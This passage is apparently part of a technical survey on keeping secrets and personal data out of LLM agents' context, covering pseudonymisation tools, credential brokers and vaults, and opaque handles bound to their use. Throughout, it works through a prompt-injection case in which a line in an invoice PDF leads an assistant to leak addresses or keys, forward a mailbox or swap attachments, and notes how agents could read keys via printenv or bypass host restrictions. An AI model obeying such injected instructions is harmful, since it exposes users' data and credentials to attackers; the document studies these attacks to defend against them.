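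For an operator with a weak token, however, the privacy setting was more dangerous than none, because with `raw` the provider would have seen the phone numbers but nothing that depended on the token.

Version 2026.2.22 removed the fallback. OpenClaw now generates and stores a separate key if the operator hasn't set one. Because the stored key doesn't change, a person's 12 characters stay the same, so a provider can tell that two conversations a month apart involve the same person without knowing who it is.

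### Pseudonyms that keep a path's shape

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) also uses keyed hashes, but with a new key for every session. The program it describes sits in the harness and rewrites everything sent to the provider, including tool output. In the paper's example of why tool output matters, an agent listed the processes running on a computer, a routine debugging step, and one process's command line contained an API key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The key was the fallback value inside a longer shell expression, so a scanner that looks for `api_key=` followed by a value would have missed it.

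SlotGuard treats strings that identify someone or something differently from strings that grant access. For an identifying string *v*, such as a path, host name or e-mail address, it computes

*u*(*v*) = HMAC_*k*(*τ*(*v*) ∥ *v*),

where *k* is the session's secret key, *τ*(*v*) is the type of the string, and ∥ joins the two. The result is the same throughout a session and different in the next one. Xia and Park write these pseudonyms in a readable form, such as `[REPO_ROOT_1]` for the top directory of a software project.

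A model uses clues in a file path to plan, so SlotGuard hides only parts of the path. It replaces the longest known root directory, then any sensitive component, and keeps a limited part of the ending. For example, `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf` becomes `[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`. The new path still shows that the file is a PDF in a legal folder, but it no longer reveals to the provider that Alice works for Acme or that Bob may be about to lose his job.

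SlotGuard replaces each secret with a random string in the same format, for instance with the same prefix, length and alphabet. A label such as `API_KEY` can mislead the model into thinking that someone forgot to fill in the key, and can break the syntax of the surrounding command. SlotGuard draws the string uniformly from all those that fit the format, so the substitute carries no information about the secret beyond its format. The harness inserts the real key only when a local tool call requires it and removes it from any text returned to the model. The agent's machine still holds the key, unlike in designs that store it in a separate vault.

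A secret can also enter the context in pieces, perhaps half in one tool result and half in a later one, so a pattern for complete keys misses it. To handle such cases, SlotGuard keeps a graph of the session. The nodes are protected values and their substitutes, and the edges record when one string contains, derives from or refers to another. The graph relies on keywords and patterns, so it misses paraphrases.

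When the model returns a pseudonym for a path, SlotGuard checks that the pseudonym is in the session's table, has the expected type and points to a location within the permitted scope. If the model makes up a string that looks like a pseudonym, SlotGuard treats it as ordinary text.

### What SlotGuard hid and what it cost

Xia and Park generated 30 sessions of work on software repositories, containing 9,229 file paths, and marked 20,814 sensitive characters in them. After rewriting, none of those characters remained in the text for the provider. Of the rewritten paths, 93.6% kept their file extension and all kept at least one harmless component.

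In 200 further sessions containing 852 planted credentials, SlotGuard leaked none. Typed placeholders, which are pseudonyms made of a category and a code, leaked 23.5% of the credentials and at least one in every session. These placeholders were modelled on an open-source tool called VibeGuard. All 200 credentials that appeared in pieces leaked, which accounts for the entire 23.5% (200 of 852). SlotGuard's whole advantage on this measure therefore comes from that one pattern, which the graph handles.

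To measure how the rewriting affected the models' performance, they gave four models 200 workflow tasks each. In the table below, "generic redaction" means replacing every sensitive value with a bare label such as `PATH`.

| Text the model received | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Rewritten by SlotGuard | 100% | 98% | 93.5% | 89.5% |
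| With typed placeholders | 21.5% | 20.5% | 31.5% | 38.5% |
| With generic redaction | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

Generic redaction scored the same with every model, which suggests that the method is responsible for the score. If every path reads `PATH`, the harness can't match the model's request to a particular file, however good the model is. Typed placeholders distinguish files but hide their locations and file types. Two of the models scored no lower with SlotGuard, but DeepSeek lost 10.5 points, and Xia and Park don't explain why.

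A smaller test supports the idea that shape matters. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SlotGuard completed 10 of 12 tasks. When it didn't preserve path endings, it completed six, and none of the model's responses was ready to execute. It also completed six without the look-alike secrets. With so few tasks, these differences are only suggestive.

The researchers also built a test from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that simulates work at a software firm. They took 40 file paths from it and placed each under four different root directories, which made 160 items. The models chose the right file in 87.5% to 95% of cases with SlotGuard and 90% to 95% with unaltered text. They did so in 26.9% to 36.9% of cases with typed placeholders and never with generic redaction. The models only had to select a file and did not carry out the benchmark's original tasks.

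All of these data are synthetic or replayed. A leak rate of zero means SlotGuard caught the strings its developers had planted or marked. Nobody tried to reconstruct hidden values from the remaining text. The tasks also depend heavily on paths, which favours a method that preserves them. Real logs will contain sensitive strings that no rule anticipates. On a separate test of 30 file names, SlotGuard's rules found only 40% of the sensitive ones. Adding a small local model raised this to 100%, though the reported scores imply that about one in six of the flagged names was harmless. The local model took about 0.7 seconds per pass, while the rules rewrite a whole agent turn in about 14 microseconds.

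In tests, SlotGuard restored all 9,229 paths correctly and rejected all 64 invalid requests, including invented pseudonyms and attempts to leave the permitted directory. In another set of 24 difficult inputs, it missed one, the absolute path `/root/.ssh/id_rsa`, which was outside the permitted scope. Attackers are likely to look for this file early because it conventionally holds the private key that a machine's administrator uses to log in to other machines.

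### Strings that the detector misses

A pseudonym protects only what the harness detects, and LLM-Redactor gives the fullest account of how much it misses. Agyemang and colleagues compared eight ways to keep text from a provider. They ran four in full, namely answering on a local model, pseudonyms, rewriting by a local model, and random word changes. They built only partial demonstrations of protected hardware, splitting a model between machines, computing on encrypted text, and dividing the text among several servers.

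The test set has 1,300 synthetic prompts with 4,014 marked passages. A leak meant that the outgoing text contained a marked passage or any piece of one at least four characters long.

| Protection | Personal data in prose | Secrets in configuration files | Company code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonyms, with patterns only | 81.2% | 52.1% | 90.5% |
| Pseudonyms, with patterns and name recognition | 15.3% | 31.8% | 58.5% |
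| The same, plus rewriting | 13.9% | 31.6% | 55.8% |
| The same, plus rewriting and local answering | 0.6% | 6.4% | 31.3% |

The 0.6% in the last row is due more to local answering than to pseudonyms. The local model, with three billion parameters, handled 472 of the 500 prompts with personal data, so only 28 went to the provider. It handled only 38% of the prompts with company code, where leaks remained common. An agent that needs a strong model for most of its work will benefit less from combining local answering with pseudonyms.

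How much leaked also depended on the kind of string. With name recognition, no e-mail address or phone number in the prose leaked in full, but 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of company names did. Employee numbers leaked in 79.8% of cases, but none leaked after the researchers added a pattern for `EMP-` followed by four to six digits. A custom pattern is therefore easy to add and effective if the company's identifiers have a distinctive form. The number 1842 has no distinctive form, and a pattern for any four digits would also replace years and amounts on the invoice.

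Agyemang and colleagues tested how pseudonyms affect answers by having a model with four billion parameters answer prompts with and without them, then judge which answer was better. The model preferred the answer to the original prompt in 78% of 50 cases with personal data and 80% of 50 cases with secrets. The researchers call the loss of quality modest, but a preference count doesn't show how much worse the other answers were. SlotGuard's better results come from tasks that mostly require the model to handle paths correctly, and they may not carry over to an assistant that writes letters about people whose names have been replaced.

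### Identity without a name

Even with a perfect detector, pseudonyms would leave other identifying facts in the text. The remaining 200 prompts in LLM-Redactor describe people without a conventional identifier, for instance a finance chief whose wife works at a competitor. On 20 of these prompts, the researchers used a small model to classify whether the outgoing text still identified the same person or organisation. The model classified 95% as identifying with no protection, 95% with pseudonyms and 100% after rewriting. The small sample and small model make this a weak measurement, but the explanation is convincing. These prompts are about the relationships between people, so a program that removed the relationships would also remove the question.

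PromptGraph tries to hide some of this evidence and keep what the task needs. It gives each phrase *i* a privacy score *P_i*, the higher of two values. One measures whether the phrase itself looks sensitive. The other measures how much hiding the phrase lowers a local classifier's confidence about some sensitive attribute. For pairs of phrases that are close in meaning, a score *I_ij* measures how much either helps to predict the other, as an estimate of what the task would lose. The program then looks for the set of phrases *S* that maximises

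Σ *P_i* − *λ* Σ *I_ij*,

where the first sum covers the phrases in *S*, the second covers each pair with at least one phrase in *S*, and *λ* sets the weight of usefulness against privacy. It approximates the answer by repeatedly adding the phrase with the largest net gain, until no addition helps.

Gu and colleagues tested it with three models of seven or eight billion parameters and simulated an attacker who sees only the protected prompt and the raw response. The attacker recovered exact values in 4.5% to 5.0% of cases and inferred the sensitive attribute in about 35%, compared with 70% under pattern-based masking alone. Removing the contextual part of the score raised the quality of the Llama model's code from 0.536 to 0.650 on the paper's scale, but the attacker then inferred the attribute in 55.5% of cases. Hiding context therefore improves privacy but makes the output less useful.

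Gu and colleagues don't report results for unprotected prompts, so we can't tell how much accuracy the protection loses. With protected prompts, the Llama model scored 24.8% on medical exam questions, which is close to chance for questions with four or five options. They also tested only single prompts, while an agent's context accumulates facts over many calls.

Stable pseudonyms become weaker over time because the provider can collect everything the session contains about the supplier behind `EMAIL_1`, including what it sells, when it sends invoices and which bank it uses. If one passage identifies the supplier, perhaps a letterhead on page 12 of the PDF, the provider can link all the rest to a named company. The harness can't avoid this by changing the pseudonym at every mention, because the model needs stable ones to follow who is who. SlotGuard uses a new key for each session, which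 stops the provider from matching the pseudonyms of two sessions directly, but Xia and Park acknowledge that retained path endings and surrounding text can still connect them. The provider may also know from billing which company it is dealing with.

### When the adversary wrote the PDF

Pseudonyms protect much less against an instruction in the invoice, because they change what the model reads without changing what it can do. Xia and Park state that SlotGuard can't stop a prompt injection from sending data out.

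Suppose the line on page 37 is an instruction for the assistant to send the approver's address to an outside web server. The model has received only the pseudonym `EMAIL_2`, so it puts that in the web request. A harness that resolves pseudonyms in every argument of every tool call will act as a confused deputy, inserting the real address and sending it to the attacker. If the harness resolves e-mail pseudonyms only in the recipient field of the mail tool, the attacker's server receives only the string `EMAIL_2`. Against this adversary, a designer should decide for each tool argument whether the harness may resolve a pseudonym there. The checks that Xia and Park describe cover whether a pseudonym exists, its type and the scope of a path, but not who will receive the value.

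The attacker can also write pseudonyms into the PDF. If numbering starts at 1, `EMAIL_1` almost certainly exists, and an instruction to copy the invoice to `EMAIL_1` passes any check against the table. An outsider can't guess identifiers that depend on a secret key, as SlotGuard's do. LLM-Redactor puts rare bracket characters around its pseudonyms so that they aren't accidentally confused with ordinary text, but an attacker who knows the program can type the same characters. A harness that uses numbered pseudonyms can prevent this attack by altering any text in an incoming document that already has the form of a pseudonym before it inserts its own.

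Pseudonyms can help a fraudster by hiding a warning sign. If a thief writes from `accounts@suppl1er.example`, with a digit in place of a letter, a model might detect the difference when it sees this address beside the real one, but it can't when it sees only `EMAIL_1` and `EMAIL_3`. Pseudonyms can hide a false bank account number in the same way. The harness has to check the address against the company's supplier records instead, and can then tell the model that `EMAIL_3` doesn't belong to a known supplier.

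## Using credentials without showing them to the model

The model has to refer to a supplier's address to write to the supplier, so a harness that hides the address must supply a pseudonym. The mail service's key needs no pseudonym, because it only proves to the service that a request comes from the company, and other code can add it after the model has written the tool call. SlotGuard's look-alike keys hide the real key from the provider but leave it on the machine where the agent runs commands. A stricter design also keeps the real key off that machine.

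### How a pasted key spreads

A key is a *bearer token*, a string that gives access to whoever presents it. Unlike a supplier's name, it lets a thief act as the company from any computer until the company cancels it.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the exposure into five stages. Applied to the invoice assistant, they are:

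1. **Introduction.** A developer writes the key into the assistant's instructions, or a user pastes it into the chat.
2. **Propagation.** The harness copies the key, with the rest of the context, into the conversation history, logs, stored memory and error reports. The model may also write it into code.
3. **Trigger.** The line on page 37 tells the assistant to disclose or misuse the key. A malicious tool result or an ordinary model error can have the same effect.
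4. **Execution.** Someone uses the key, and the mail service allows everything the key permits.
5. **Persistence.** The key keeps working after the session ends, outside the company's control.

The best evidence on how credentials spread comes from agent *skills*, packages of written instructions and scripts that an agent can load. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found credential leaks in 520 of the 17,022 skills it examined from one marketplace. Of the 1,371 issues it classed as vulnerabilities, 1,007 (73.5%) came from debugging statements that printed a secret. On an ordinary server, such a statement writes to a log that few people can open. But an agent's harness puts the printed text into the model's context, where an attacker can use an injected instruction to request it.

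*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found fewer such leaks in a different collection. An automated search flagged 2,511 skills, about 5% of the total, but the paper confirmed 22 leaks and estimated about 125 more from a sample. Together, these make up roughly 0.3% of the collection. The paper reports that Chen and colleagues confirmed 352 leaks, or about 2% of their sample. Chen and colleagues ran the skills, which reveals secrets that appear only at run time, so the 0.3% figure is probably an underestimate.

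Chen and colleagues also found that developers had removed keys from 107 original repositories, but the keys remained in more than 50 independent copies. The owner of an exposed key therefore has to cancel it with the service that issued it, because copies can remain after the key is deleted from a file or a chat.

Kenney and colleagues argue that a design can eliminate the first two stages. If the key never enters the context or the machine where the agent's code runs, most of the places that would copy it never receive it. This doesn't eliminate execution, because an agent without the key can still ask for a harmful operation.

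### Three places to keep the key

The model may have a shell, a tool that runs any command, inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment for the agent's code. If the model follows the attacker's instruction, what the agent can steal through the shell depends on where the developer put the key.

| Location of the key | What the injected agent can read | What the attacker can gain |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | The key, without running a command | Use of the key from anywhere |
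| In the agent's process environment | The key, after a command such as `printenv` | Use of the key from anywhere |
| Outside the sandbox | A name or placeholder for the key | Requests made through the agent |

The process environment is a set of named values that the operating system gives a program when it starts. A key stored there doesn't reach the model provider until the agent runs `printenv`, which adds the key to the context as part of the tool result.

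A secrets manager, which stores keys in encrypted form, doesn't solve this by itself. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that the agent's code can still read a stored secret once a developer has placed it in the environment. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents at a healthcare technology company. One had 12 API keys in its shell configuration file, including credentials for GitHub and Amazon's model service. Another had all its credentials in a configuration file that any process on the machine could read.

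Some standard tools also keep keys in the environment. The Model Context Protocol specifies that servers running locally alongside the agent should take their credentials from there. OpenAI warns developers that other code in the same environment can read those values.

According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, the hosted version of Codex gives secrets only to the scripts that set up the machine, and removes them before the agent starts. Ordinary environment variables remain for the whole task. Removing secrets before the agent starts works for a key that downloads a private software package during setup, provided the setup script doesn't leave a copy in a file. The invoice assistant can't use this method because it needs the mail key when it sends the message.

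### Adding the key on the way out

The assistant can send mail without holding the key if a *credential broker* makes the authenticated request. The broker is a trusted component outside the sandbox that holds keys and adds them to outgoing requests. The model names only a *connector*, a stored record that links a service's address to a key:

```
Model writes      send_mail(connector="company-mail",
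                            to="approver@company.example", ...)
Sandbox sends     POST https://mail.example/send        (no key)
Broker checks     May company-mail be used at mail.example?  Yes
Broker sends      POST https://mail.example/send
                  Authorization: Bearer mk-41c9-EXAMPLE
Service returns   "Sent", and a copy of the request's headers
Broker returns    "Sent"
```

The broker adds the key only to requests sent to an address in the connector's record. If the attacker's line causes the model to send the same request to `attacker.example`, which isn't in the record, the broker doesn't add the key.

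The sandbox must also have no other route to the network, or the agent could bypass the broker's checks. The developer joe-b-security (2026) built a coding agent that will not start with stored secrets unless the operating system blocks direct connections from the sandbox.

The response can also expose the key, because a service may include it in an error message or repeat the headers it received. The agent by joe-b-security removes secrets from the output before adding it to the session history. The sample code in OpenAI's *Shell* guide sends a test key to a website that returns the request's headers, and prompts the model to report what it sees. The guide says that raw keys don't appear in the model's context. In this example, that can be true only if something removes the key from the response, and the guide doesn't describe such a step.

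Many command-line programs read a key from an environment variable and fail if it's missing. For these, a broker can put a *placeholder* in the variable. The program copies the placeholder into its request, and the broker replaces it with the real key as the request leaves the sandbox. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes this method and explains that developers can choose whether the replacement applies to a request's headers, its body or both.

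For a mail service, it matters whether the broker replaces placeholders only in headers or also in the body. Suppose the attacker's line tells the assistant to copy the variable's value into an e-mail to an outside address. The assistant has only the placeholder, and its request goes to the approved mail service. If the broker also replaces placeholders in the body, it writes the real key into the e-mail, and the mail service delivers it to the attacker. If it replaces them only in headers, the attacker receives a useless placeholder. Anthropic recommends the narrower setting where possible, but by default the broker replaces placeholders in both places.

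Placeholders fail when a program has to calculate something from the key. Some services, including Amazon's, require a signature computed from the key and the request, and a signature computed from the placeholder is invalid. OpenAI advises developers to keep such a key in their own application and give the model a tool that performs the whole operation. With Anthropic's broker, a program can use its placeholder in a login exchange to obtain a temporary token, but the broker doesn't hide that token in the reply, so the agent can read it. Anthropic tells developers to perform the exchange themselves and store the resulting token.

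### Looking for the key from inside the sandbox

On 27 September 2026, Kenney and colleagues, who work for Corvic, tested the company's broker, Corvic Security Vault. They ran Python code in its sandbox and searched for keys as an agent compromised by prompt injection might. They set the expected result of each probe in advance. One experiment used a connector for GitHub, and the other used one for FRED, an economic data service.

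In the GitHub experiment, the code prepared and sent a request with no authorization header and received the account's details, so the vault must have added the key. The researchers found no key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables or at 12 file locations where programs commonly store credentials. No key appeared in replies from websites that return the headers they receive, either. A call to OpenAI's API failed for lack of authentication, even with the GitHub connector attached. Two internal addresses from which cloud machines often obtain credentials didn't respond within six seconds.

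All 16 probes, covering seven kinds of control, gave the expected result. The FRED connector failed, however, because its record specified that the vault should put the key in an authorization header, while FRED requires it as a parameter in the web address. The mistake didn't disclose anything. The paper counts the successful GitHub call among its 16 passes and doesn't count the FRED call as a failed probe, because it scored functionality separately from security.

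The failure also makes the other FRED results less informative. The searches of the file system and the cloud addresses took place only in that experiment, which had no successful call to confirm that the vault was supplying a usable key.

The researchers acknowledge that their sample was small and that they did not test redirects, the renewal of expired tokens, or an approved service that an attacker had taken over. They also say they did not verify how the vault encrypts keys or separates customers. Sixteen probes that a vendor chose for its own product are reasonable evidence that the mechanism works as designed, but weak evidence of how well it would withstand a skilled attacker.

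### A credential that a program cannot print

*Turn* (Kizito, 2026) moves part of the protection into a programming language for agents. In most languages a key is an ordinary string, so a forgotten debugging statement can print it. A Turn program that needs access to the payment service Stripe requests an `Identity` value, which contains the name "stripe" but not the key. The interpreter, which runs Turn code, does not let programs convert the value to a string, write it as JSON or pass it to an output tool. When a program uses the value in a web request, the interpreter's host code reads the real key from its own process environment and adds the authorization header.

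Kizito reports four tests, all of which passed. Two confirm that neither the printed form nor the program's memory contains the key. The other two check that an `Identity` value carries no uncertainty score and that two requests for access produce independent values. None of the tests runs a hostile program, so they don't settle the paper's question of whether the protection holds against one.

The restriction should prevent the debugging leaks that Chen and colleagues found, but it doesn't replace a broker. Kizito's definition of an `Identity` value doesn't include a permitted destination, so unless the host code checks the address, a model could make the program send the key to an attacker's server. The key also remains in the interpreter's environment, so a shell tool that inherited this environment could read it.

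### What the agent platforms document

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered *vaults*, stores for credentials that a developer attaches to an agent's session. OpenClaw has a similar broker.

| Product | What code in the agent's environment holds | Where the broker adds the real key |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents | Placeholder | Hosts the developer lists, or any host if the developer selects "unrestricted" |
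| OpenAI's Agents API | Placeholder | Exact host names, over encrypted connections only |
| OpenClaw | Placeholder | The host bound to the key; it refuses requests to others |

OpenAI uses one list to control which hosts the sandbox can contact and another to control which of those hosts may receive a particular key. The agent can therefore read a public website without the broker sending the mail key there. Docker's *Authenticate cloud agents* requires exact host names for custom secrets and rejects wildcards, which would cover every address under a domain.

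OpenClaw answers a refused request with the exact command that would add the new host to the key's list. This is convenient for the operator, but an agent with permission to run the command could bypass the restriction. OpenClaw also leaves login details for the broker in the agent's environment. They are valid for one run, so they are much less useful to a thief than the key.

OpenClaw also has a way to avoid exposing a credential to the model when the user first enters it. The agent can request a new credential by name, and the user types the value into a masked field. According to OpenClaw, the value goes directly into the store and never enters the chat or the model's context.

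Pluto Security tested Claude Managed Agents from the outside and considers the vault its strongest protection. Removing the settings that direct traffic through the broker did not let the agent bypass it, because a firewall blocked direct connections. The default settings are much looser, allowing access to the whole internet and enabling all eight tools without requiring approval.

When a developer replaces a key, Anthropic passes the new one to sessions that are already running, while OpenAI's placeholders require the developer to start a new session. Deleting a key from OpenAI's vault doesn't cancel it with the service that issued it or stop a running session, so an employer who suspects theft has to cancel the key and stop the session separately.

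A vault keeps the key out of the text that the model provider processes, but in these two products the provider also runs the vault. This protects the key from someone who reads the provider's logs, but the customer still depends on the provider's storage. Kenney and colleagues cite a June 2024 warning from Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models, which had detected unauthorized access to its users' stored secrets and advised them to replace their keys. Anthropic also lets customers keep the keys themselves by running the agent's sandbox on their own machines with their own broker.

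### Misuse without theft

The strongest objection to this approach is that an attacker may not need the key. If the assistant follows the instruction on page 37 and forwards the mailbox, the broker receives a request for the approved mail service and adds the key, which makes the broker the confused deputy.

Kenney and colleagues' own ratings support the objection. They rated the likelihood and impact of eight threats from 1 to 5, before and after adding a vault, and multiplied the two ratings to score each threat. The scores are their judgments, not measurements.

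| Threat | Without a vault | With a vault |
|---|---|---|
| User pastes a secret into the prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Key sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Agent finds a key in its environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connector with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Thief reuses a long-lived key | 20 | 8 |
| Key leaks through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

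The scores for direct exposure of the key fall the most. The score for a connector with too many permissions falls only from 20 to 15, because a key with permission to delete records can still be used to delete them when a broker presents it. The drop from 25 to 12 for prompt injection looks too large for the invoice assistant, whose attacker wants the mail more than the key. The paper proposes running an established injection benchmark against an agent with a vault, which would replace this guess with a measurement.

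Keeping the key from the agent still limits the damage. A thief with the key can use it at any time and from any machine until the company cancels it. An attacker who can only influence the agent has to work through its session, at the speed and volume the broker allows. Maiti's broker, for example, limits the rate and size of requests. Every request also passes through the broker, where the company can record or block it.

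Three further controls reduce what the attacker can do through the session. The first is the key's *scope*, the set of operations the service permits with it. An on-behalf-of login would replace the company's single mail key with a token for employee 1842 alone, and separate tokens for reading and sending would let the company restrict each. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should request only the scopes they need, and servers must reject tokens issued for a different server.

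The second control limits where the data can go. A list of permitted hosts isn't enough here, because the approver's copy of the invoice and the attacker's copy of the mailbox both leave through `mail.example`. The broker has to read the request and check the recipient, for instance by allowing only addresses inside the company. Kenney and colleagues recommend that ordinary code check the method, path, amount of data and user's permissions for each request.

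That rule would stop the mailbox from being forwarded, but also a legitimate reply to the supplier. The third control, for such cases, is a person's approval, which the paper recommends for transfers, deletions and anything published outside the company. The approval must cover the exact request the broker sends, or the agent could change the recipient after employee 1842 has agreed.

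## References to records, files and sessions

The broker can add the mail key to the request that sends the invoice, but the model still has to specify which file to attach. The string it uses to identify the file affects what the provider learns, what an attacker can reach, and how often the assistant attaches the wrong document.

### Six ways to name a file

The carelessly designed harness uses the path `/mail/1842/inbox/invoice.pdf`. A model can easily copy this path and identify the file from it, but the path also exposes the employee number, and anyone who has seen one such path can construct others. A database row number doesn't indicate what the file contains, but it reveals roughly how many records exist, and the next number is probably valid too.

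A *UUID* is a 128-bit identifier, usually written as 36 characters, that any program can generate without consulting a central register. Version 4 is random except for six fixed bits. Versions 1 and 7 contain the time of creation, so they reveal when they were generated and are easier to guess. A random handle works like a version 4 UUID, but the developer chooses its length and can add a prefix that shows what kind of object it refers to.

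A *signed URL* is a web address that contains a file's location, an expiry time and a signature. The file's owner computes the signature from the rest of the address with a secret key. The storage service checks the signature and the expiry time and, if both are valid, delivers the file to whoever asked, so a browser can download it without an account. A signed URL in a model's context is therefore a bearer token for one file, and anyone who obtains it can download the file until the URL expires. It also reveals the file's location.

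The remaining option is a short index such as `doc_3`, which has a meaning only within one session.

| String | What it discloses | Can an outsider guess it? | Does possession alone give access? | Copying by a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row number | Rough number and order of records | Yes | Only if the server omits its check | Easy, but a slip may name another record |
| Readable path or name | Owner, folder, subject | Often | Only if the server omits its check | Easy |
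| UUID, version 4 | Nothing | No | Only if the server omits its check | Harder |
| Signed URL | Location and expiry time | No | Yes, until it expires | Hardest, because of its length |
| Random handle | Nothing, apart from any prefix | Not if it is long enough | Only if the server omits its check | Harder as it gets longer |
| Per-session index | Order within the session | Yes, but it is useless outside the session | No | Easy, but a slip may name another file |

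### How long a random handle should be

Suppose a server has *n* live handles, each with *b* random bits. A single guess matches one of them with probability at most *n*/2^*b*. The chance that at least one of several guesses succeeds can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so for *q* guesses

P(success) ≤ *qn* / 2^*b*.

With 1,000 live handles and 10,000 guesses, *qn* is 10^7. At 32 bits the bound is about 0.23%, but an attacker who makes 10,000 guesses every day would find a handle in about 430 days on average. At 128 bits the bound is 3 in 10^32.

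An attacker can test a random handle only by sending it to the server. The server can therefore keep *q* small by limiting the rate of tool calls, which Model Context Protocol requires.

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) recommends at least 128 random bits when a server has no login to check, and gives a version 4 UUID as an example. Such a UUID has only 122 random bits, but the upper bound on the attack's chance of success is still about 2 in 10^30. The document's sample handle, `bsk_a1b2c3`, is a worse example to follow. If its last six characters were random hexadecimal digits, they would carry 24 bits, and the bound for the same attack would be 60%.

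The formula also assumes the bits are random. A handle such as `cart_user42_2026-03-11`, Alexander's example of what to avoid, is 22 characters long, but anyone who knows the user's number and the date can work it out.

### Why an unguessable string is not permission

An attacker doesn't have to guess a handle that is already in the context. Suppose the mailbox search returned long random handles for the invoice and for a payroll file. The line on page 37 could exploit them in three ways:

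- **Leak.** The model puts the payroll handle into a web request to the attacker, who then presents it to the file server.
- **Replay.** Someone finds the handle in a log a month later and uses it again.
- **Swap.** The model attaches the payroll file to the e-mail instead of the invoice.

Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls the use of another person's handle "state handle hijacking". The server creates a handle for one user, an attacker obtains or guesses it, and the server acts on it without checking who is calling. This is another case of a missing object-level authorization check. The guidance forbids servers with a login system to treat possession of a handle as authentication. It also recommends that they store each object under a combined key, `<user_id>:<handle>`, and take the user ID from the verified login token. The server then looks up the victim's handle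 under the attacker's own ID and finds nothing.

Such a key stops outsiders from using the leaked handle and stops anyone but its owner from replaying it. It does not prevent the swap, because employee 1842 is allowed to read the payroll file and the request comes from her assistant. To prevent the swap, the server or the harness has to restrict what she, or an agent acting for her, can do with each file.

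### From capabilities to opaque handles

Capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, were already well established when he wrote in 1988. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder describe two ways to guard an object. The guard can keep a list of the people allowed in and check each visitor's identity, or it can admit anyone who presents a valid ticket. A capability is a ticket that nobody can forge. With tickets, however, the object's owner may not know who holds them and may find it hard to take them back.

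An operating system can make capabilities unforgeable by keeping them in memory that programs can't alter. A program can use a capability or pass it on through the system, but it can't create one by writing the right characters. A language model has no such protected memory, and everything it holds is text. If a server admits whoever presents the string, the developer's intended capability is an ordinary bearer token, which works for anyone who copies it.

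*FlowFence* (Fernandes, Paupore and colleagues, 2016) dealt with a similar problem in smart homes, where an app might need a camera image to unlock a door but have no reason to send the image anywhere else. The developer splits the app in two. The code that computes on the image runs in a sandbox, and the rest of the app receives an *opaque handle*, which it can store and pass on but can't turn back into the image. The system tracks which data went into each result and checks this record before releasing the result.

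In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) apply opaque handles to language-model agents, citing both works. They note that FlowFence could confine the program that handled the data, whereas an agent's model has internal state that nobody can inspect and can pass information on in ordinary prose. Their design therefore withholds the protected value and gives the model a handle and a short summary to plan from.

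### A handle bound to its use

In SecureClaw, a trusted component called the gateway intercepts sensitive tool results. It stores the invoice outside the agent's reach and creates a handle:

handle = HMAC_*k*(nonce ∥ session ∥ object),

where *k* is a secret key and the *nonce* is a value that the gateway uses only once. The handle is neither a hash of the invoice's contents nor an encrypted copy of them, so nobody can recover the invoice from it. Because the nonce changes, reading the same file twice produces two unrelated handles.

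The trusted components find the stored value by looking the handle up, so a random string of the same length would do the job equally well. What makes this handle safer than a plain UUID is the record stored with it. For the invoice, which Ma and Schmid call `INV_42` for readability, the record might contain:

| Field | Value | Misuse that it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Employee 1842 | Another user presents a leaked handle |
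| Session | This conversation | An instruction in a different conversation uses the handle |
| Expiry | 17:00 today | Someone finds the handle in a log next month |
| Object version | 3 | Someone replaces the file after the approval |
| Permitted destinations | The approver's address | The assistant sends the file to an outsider |

The record alone would not stop an agent that could call the mail service directly. SecureClaw therefore gives access to the service only to an *executor*, a trusted component that runs no language model. When the assistant wants to send the invoice, the request passes through these steps:

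1. The model proposes an action, "send mail", with the arguments `INV_42` and the approver's address.
2. The gateway adds the caller and session from the login, along with details such as the file's version. The model can't set these fields.
3. The gateway writes the complete request in a fixed format and computes an HMAC of it with a second secret key. Any later change to the request would produce a different result.
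4. A policy engine, which applies the company's rules, approves or refuses the request and ties its decision to that HMAC.
5. The executor computes the HMAC again from the request it is about to carry out, and checks that the approval matches.
6. It checks that the approval is recent and that nobody has used it before.
7. If the action requires a person's confirmation, it checks for that too.
8. It checks the restrictions in the handle's record.
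9. Only then does it retrieve the invoice and send it.

If any check fails, the executor sends nothing. It retrieves the file only after all the checks pass, so a refusal can't disclose anything from the file. The model receives a reason code and perhaps a suggestion, such as saving a draft for the employee to approve.

The HMAC in step 3 keeps a compromised agent from changing the recipient after approval. Ma and Schmid's executor rejected every altered or replayed request in their own tests.

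Permission checks only partly prevent the swap. If the payroll file's record doesn't list the approver as a permitted destination, the executor won't send the file there. But if the mailbox holds two invoices that may both go to the approver, and the injected line makes the model send the fraudulent one, every check passes. Ma and Schmid acknowledge that a permitted action may still not be what the user wanted. A confirmation screen showing the supplier and amount from the stored file would give employee 1842 a chance to notice the swap.

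### How MCP replaced sessions with handles

A server often has to keep something between tool calls, such as a shopping basket or an open browser window. Until 2026, an MCP server reached over the web could issue a session ID when an application connected. The application returned the ID in a header of each request, and the server used it to find the right basket, so the ID was never part of the model's input.

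The Model Context Protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 removed these sessions. Servers should instead use "explicit, server-minted handles passed as ordinary tool arguments" (Model Context Protocol, 2026, changelog). A tool creates a handle, and the model passes it back later (Model Context Protocol, 2026, release announcement). Any state that spans several requests must have an explicit identifier, which the client sends each time (Model Context Protocol, *Overview*). The current draft on the protocol's official site contains the same rule.

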